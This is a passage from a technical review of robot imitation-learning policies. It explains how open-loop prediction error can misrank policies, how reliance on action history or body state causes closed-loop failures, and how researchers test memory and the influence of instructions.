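In open-loop evaluation, a policy predicts the expert's action at each moment of a recording, and its predictions don't affect what it observes next. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts, and its actions determine what it observes next.

The previous action is far less informative in a closed-loop run than in a recording, although the input has the same name and format in both. In a recording, it is the expert's action and reflects what the expert saw and understood, so a policy that copies it relies on the expert's perception. In a closed-loop run, the previous action is the policy's own and reflects only what the policy itself inferred.

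Prediction error can therefore rank a worse policy above a better one. In the 100-step example, the copying policy is right on 96% of the recorded steps. Suppose another policy ignores its history, reads the phase from the image and is right on a random 90% of steps. When each policy chooses the actions itself, the copying policy never moves, while the other completes the task with some delay if its wrong steps do no lasting harm.

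Wen and colleagues measured such a reversal in Hopper. With the second network alone, without the limit on information, the policy had about ten times the prediction error of the ordinary two-observation policy, but its average reward was 683, compared with 293 for the ordinary policy. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, likewise describe the combination of low error on recordings and poor closed-loop performance as typical of causal confusion. Their method finds inputs that a policy should not see by varying the initial state of episodes.

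Self-driving research has the same problem with ego status, the car's equivalent of body state, which includes its speed. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that a planner using ego status alone can achieve state-of-the-art planning scores on nuScenes, a widely used dataset of real drives. The paper attributes this partly to an imbalance in the dataset and argues that a car could not safely drive this way. The scores don't reflect the danger because the recorded car stays on its recorded path whatever the planner proposes.

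Newer robot policies can show the reversal too. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a simulated task called Square, using 50 demonstrations and histories of different lengths. As the history grew, the error fell on both the training and held-out recordings, but the success rate also fell. They trained only one policy for each length and warn that the results may be noisy.

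The choice of evaluation therefore affects any claim about which input matters. A researcher who retrains a policy without its history may find that the history is indispensable when comparing the two policies' prediction errors, but harmful when comparing their success rates.

### Removing body state

Body state can mislead a policy even when it contains no history. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder, using 300 demonstrations at a table 80 cm high. Some versions received images and body state, while others received only images. The results table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts.

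| Version | 72 cm table | 80 cm table | 90 cm table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and body state | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Height reading shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Trained with noise on the height reading | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

A hand at height $z$ is $z-h$ above a table at height $h$. In every demonstration $h$ was 80 cm, so $z-80$ gave the same distance without looking at the table. The failures can arise if the policy uses this rule, because it would then stop 8 cm too high at a 72 cm table and aim 10 cm below the surface at a 90 cm table. Adding 8 cm to the height reading at the 72 cm table corrects the error exactly.

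Zhao and colleagues' shift has this effect, and it restored success in all 60 attempts at the new heights. The shift changed the reading but not the scene, so this result is strong evidence that the policy relied on the reading and that unfamiliar images did not cause the failures.

Success at familiar positions doesn't show whether a policy relies on body state, just as it doesn't show whether a policy relies on a redundant instruction. On LIBERO, π0 averaged 93.8% success with body state and 94.5% without it, and both versions always succeeded at the pen task on the original table.

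More varied demonstrations helped surprisingly little. Zhao and colleagues collected 30 demonstrations at each one-centimetre step in height from 75 to 84 cm, but success at the new heights of 72 and 90 cm reached only 12%.

Leaving out body state works only if the policy outputs hand movements relative to the hand's current position and the cameras show everything the task requires. With relative movements, the correct movement for a given view is the same at any table height. When the image-only policies output absolute positions or joint angles, they failed every attempt at the new heights. The need for the cameras to show everything is why the wide-angle cameras helped at 90 cm.

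An additional camera, like body state, can tie a policy to its training positions. On a table 100 cm high, the image-only policy failed every time with its overhead camera and succeeded every time without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overhead view was unfamiliar, while the wrist cameras moved with the hand and showed much the same view as in training. However, a policy that drops body state and uses only vision may need further fine-tuning when the background changes.

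### Policies that may use the past too little

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite of copying in diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it in steps to produce an action chunk, much as flow matching does. The paper compares them with regression policies, which predict the action directly.

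They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, once on demonstrations and once on a policy's own runs. Dividing the two errors gives the action predictability ratio:

$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{demonstrations}}}{\epsilon_{\text{policy}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are more predictable than the demonstrator's, as with a copycat policy. On three simulated tasks, the ratio was above 1 for regression policies but far below 1 for diffusion policies. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies underuse the past, even when they receive 16 time steps of it.

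However, the ratio describes a policy's behaviour, which can have causes other than reliance on history. A diffusion policy draws fresh noise for each chunk, so its actions may be harder to predict regardless of how it uses history. A regression policy tends to average over the demonstrations, which can make its actions smoother and easier to predict even if it doesn't use history at all. To measure reliance on history, a researcher would have to change the history itself, as conflict tests change the instruction.

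Torne and colleagues' remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones. This brought the ratio close to the demonstrators' level. On four real-robot tasks that require memory, policies trained this way averaged 70% success, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies that received the history but did not learn to predict past actions almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

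Later studies disagree about why the method works. Agarwal and colleagues' policies all predicted past actions, but longer histories still made some of them perform worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that much of the benefit could come from another part of the method, which trains the image encoder with a short history and then freezes it. Torne and colleagues had presented freezing as a way to save memory and computation. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that freezing the encoder made policies with long histories substantially worse. The three groups used different tasks and networks, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

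Agarwal and colleagues also dispute the belief that long histories usually ruin a policy. They trained nearly 200 policies with different amounts of data. In a simple lifting task, a longer history did no harm even with few demonstrations. In the Square task and a pushing task, it lowered success when data were scarce, but the drop shrank as they added demonstrations. The network architecture also mattered, and the transformer design used in earlier work often failed. Whether an additional input hurts a policy therefore depends on the data and architecture as well as the input.

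### Tasks that need the past

Sometimes the current image isn't enough to determine the action. In one of Mark and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot has to put two lemons in a bowl and then press a button, but each lemon becomes invisible once it is in the bowl, so the image looks the same after one lemon as after two. In a real-robot task that Agarwal and colleagues adapted, the robot adds exactly two scoops of marshmallows to a bowl that may already contain some, so the amount in the bowl doesn't show how many scoops the robot has added. A policy with a history of 92 time steps learned this task from 100 demonstrations.

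The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that most VLAs still observe only the current time step, because long histories require more computation and may lead a policy to rely on misleading cues. These models can't reliably solve tasks that depend on past events unless the current scene contains evidence of those events.

The image sometimes contains information that a policy would otherwise need from its action history. Agarwal and colleagues compared two tasks in which a robot moves a block to the centre of the table and then returns it to the side it came from. When the robot pushed the block, even policies with short histories usually completed the movements, although they could not reliably choose the correct side. The side of the block the pusher was on showed the direction of travel. When the robot grasped the block, both directions looked alike, and policies with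 short histories switched between moving in and moving out until they failed. History was therefore partly redundant with the image only in the pushing task, even though both tasks had the same goal.

Tests of memory are most informative at the steps where the right action depends on what happened earlier. *MemBodied* (2026) compares π0 with a version that has a memory, using 50 paired runs with the same random seeds. In one task, the robot moves a block to the centre, presses a button and puts the block back. Both policies moved the block and pressed the button in every run, and they differed only at the step of returning the block. An average over all time steps would make the memory look almost irrelevant, because only the choice of where to return the block depends on it.

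*SimpleMemVLA* (2026) describes a more direct test, which hides or replaces past video frames without changing the trained network. Hiding frames affected the policy when they contained evidence it needed for the current decision, but hiding a comparable stretch without such evidence did not, so the masking itself is unlikely to have caused the change. Replacing frames with ones from a different run redirected the robot's behaviour. Unlike a comparison of two trained policies, this test shows that a single policy relies on particular past events.

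Past actions can also supply what a single image leaves out. *PACE-WM* (2026) tests a network that predicts the outcome of actions rather than choosing them. The test uses 25 pairs of states in which a simulated arm looks nearly the same but moves at different velocities. Without the past actions, the network matched states to their futures with 50% accuracy, the same as chance. Its accuracy was still 88% with two of the 25 past actions hidden, and 93% with mild noise on all of them.

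A network may also retain less information about the past when it acts on its own. In another of Mark and colleagues' tasks, the robot enters a seven-digit code. They trained a classifier to predict from the policy's internal features how many buttons the robot had pressed. The classifier worked well on demonstrations, but its error rose on the policy's own runs, about sevenfold when the policy was trained to output chunks of ten actions and about threefold with chunks of 50.

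Mark and colleagues then rewarded the network during training for encoding the number of buttons pressed. This improved the readout on new demonstrations but reduced its accuracy on the policy's own runs from 86% to 18%. The policy's success rate also fell, from 56% to 19%. They blame poor coverage of possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length, and note that expert demonstrations contain few mistakes or recoveries. Information that a researcher can find in the network during a demonstration may therefore be missing when the robot acts.

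### Influence that passes through earlier actions

An instruction can determine a whole movement while having little effect at any single step. Suppose that $l = 1$ means "go right", $l = -1$ means "go left", and the arm starts at rest with $a_0 = 0$. At each step, the policy chooses the velocity

$$a_t = 0.95\,a_{t-1} + 0.05\,l$$

Once the arm is moving right at nearly full speed, gradient times input gives the previous action about 95% of the credit and the instruction 5%. But substituting each earlier action into the formula gives

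$$a_t = (1-0.95^t)\,l$$

so the velocity at every step is entirely due to the instruction. It reaches 0.64 after 20 steps and 0.95 after 60.

Reversing the instruction for step 61 alone lowers the velocity at that step only from 0.96 to 0.86. This drop is the instruction's direct effect at that step, with the past held fixed. Reversing the instruction from the start sends the arm left for the whole episode. This is the instruction's total effect, which includes its influence through earlier actions.

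It is just as unclear how much credit the previous action deserves. The action history adds no information of its own, because the arm started at rest and everything in the history came from the instruction. But the input is still necessary, since setting the previous action to zero at every step keeps the velocity from ever exceeding 0.05.

Attribution at one time step therefore misses most of the instruction's influence here. Similarly, part of the credit that Jain and colleagues gave to the previous action in their ALFRED policies may belong to earlier images and words.

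Policies without an action-history input have the same problem, because their actions change what they observe. An instruction may send the arm towards the soup in the first second. The next image shows the gripper near the soup, and the policy may continue towards the nearest object. Late in the reach, both an attribution score and a test that blanks the instruction would suggest that vision determines the action, even though blanking the instruction from the start might send the arm somewhere else.

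Researchers can separate these effects by varying when and for how long they alter an input. Changing the instruction during a single query, with the observation and starting noise held fixed, measures its direct effect on the next action chunk. Changing it throughout the episode measures its total effect on the outcome. Changing it during only the first second, then restoring the original, shows whether an early influence persists.

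The total effect is harder to interpret the longer the robot runs. Once the robot moves differently in the two runs, the images and joint readings also differ, and later decisions respond to those too. A difference at step 60 may come from the instruction's meaning, or only from the arm reaching an unfamiliar position at step 10 and never recovering.
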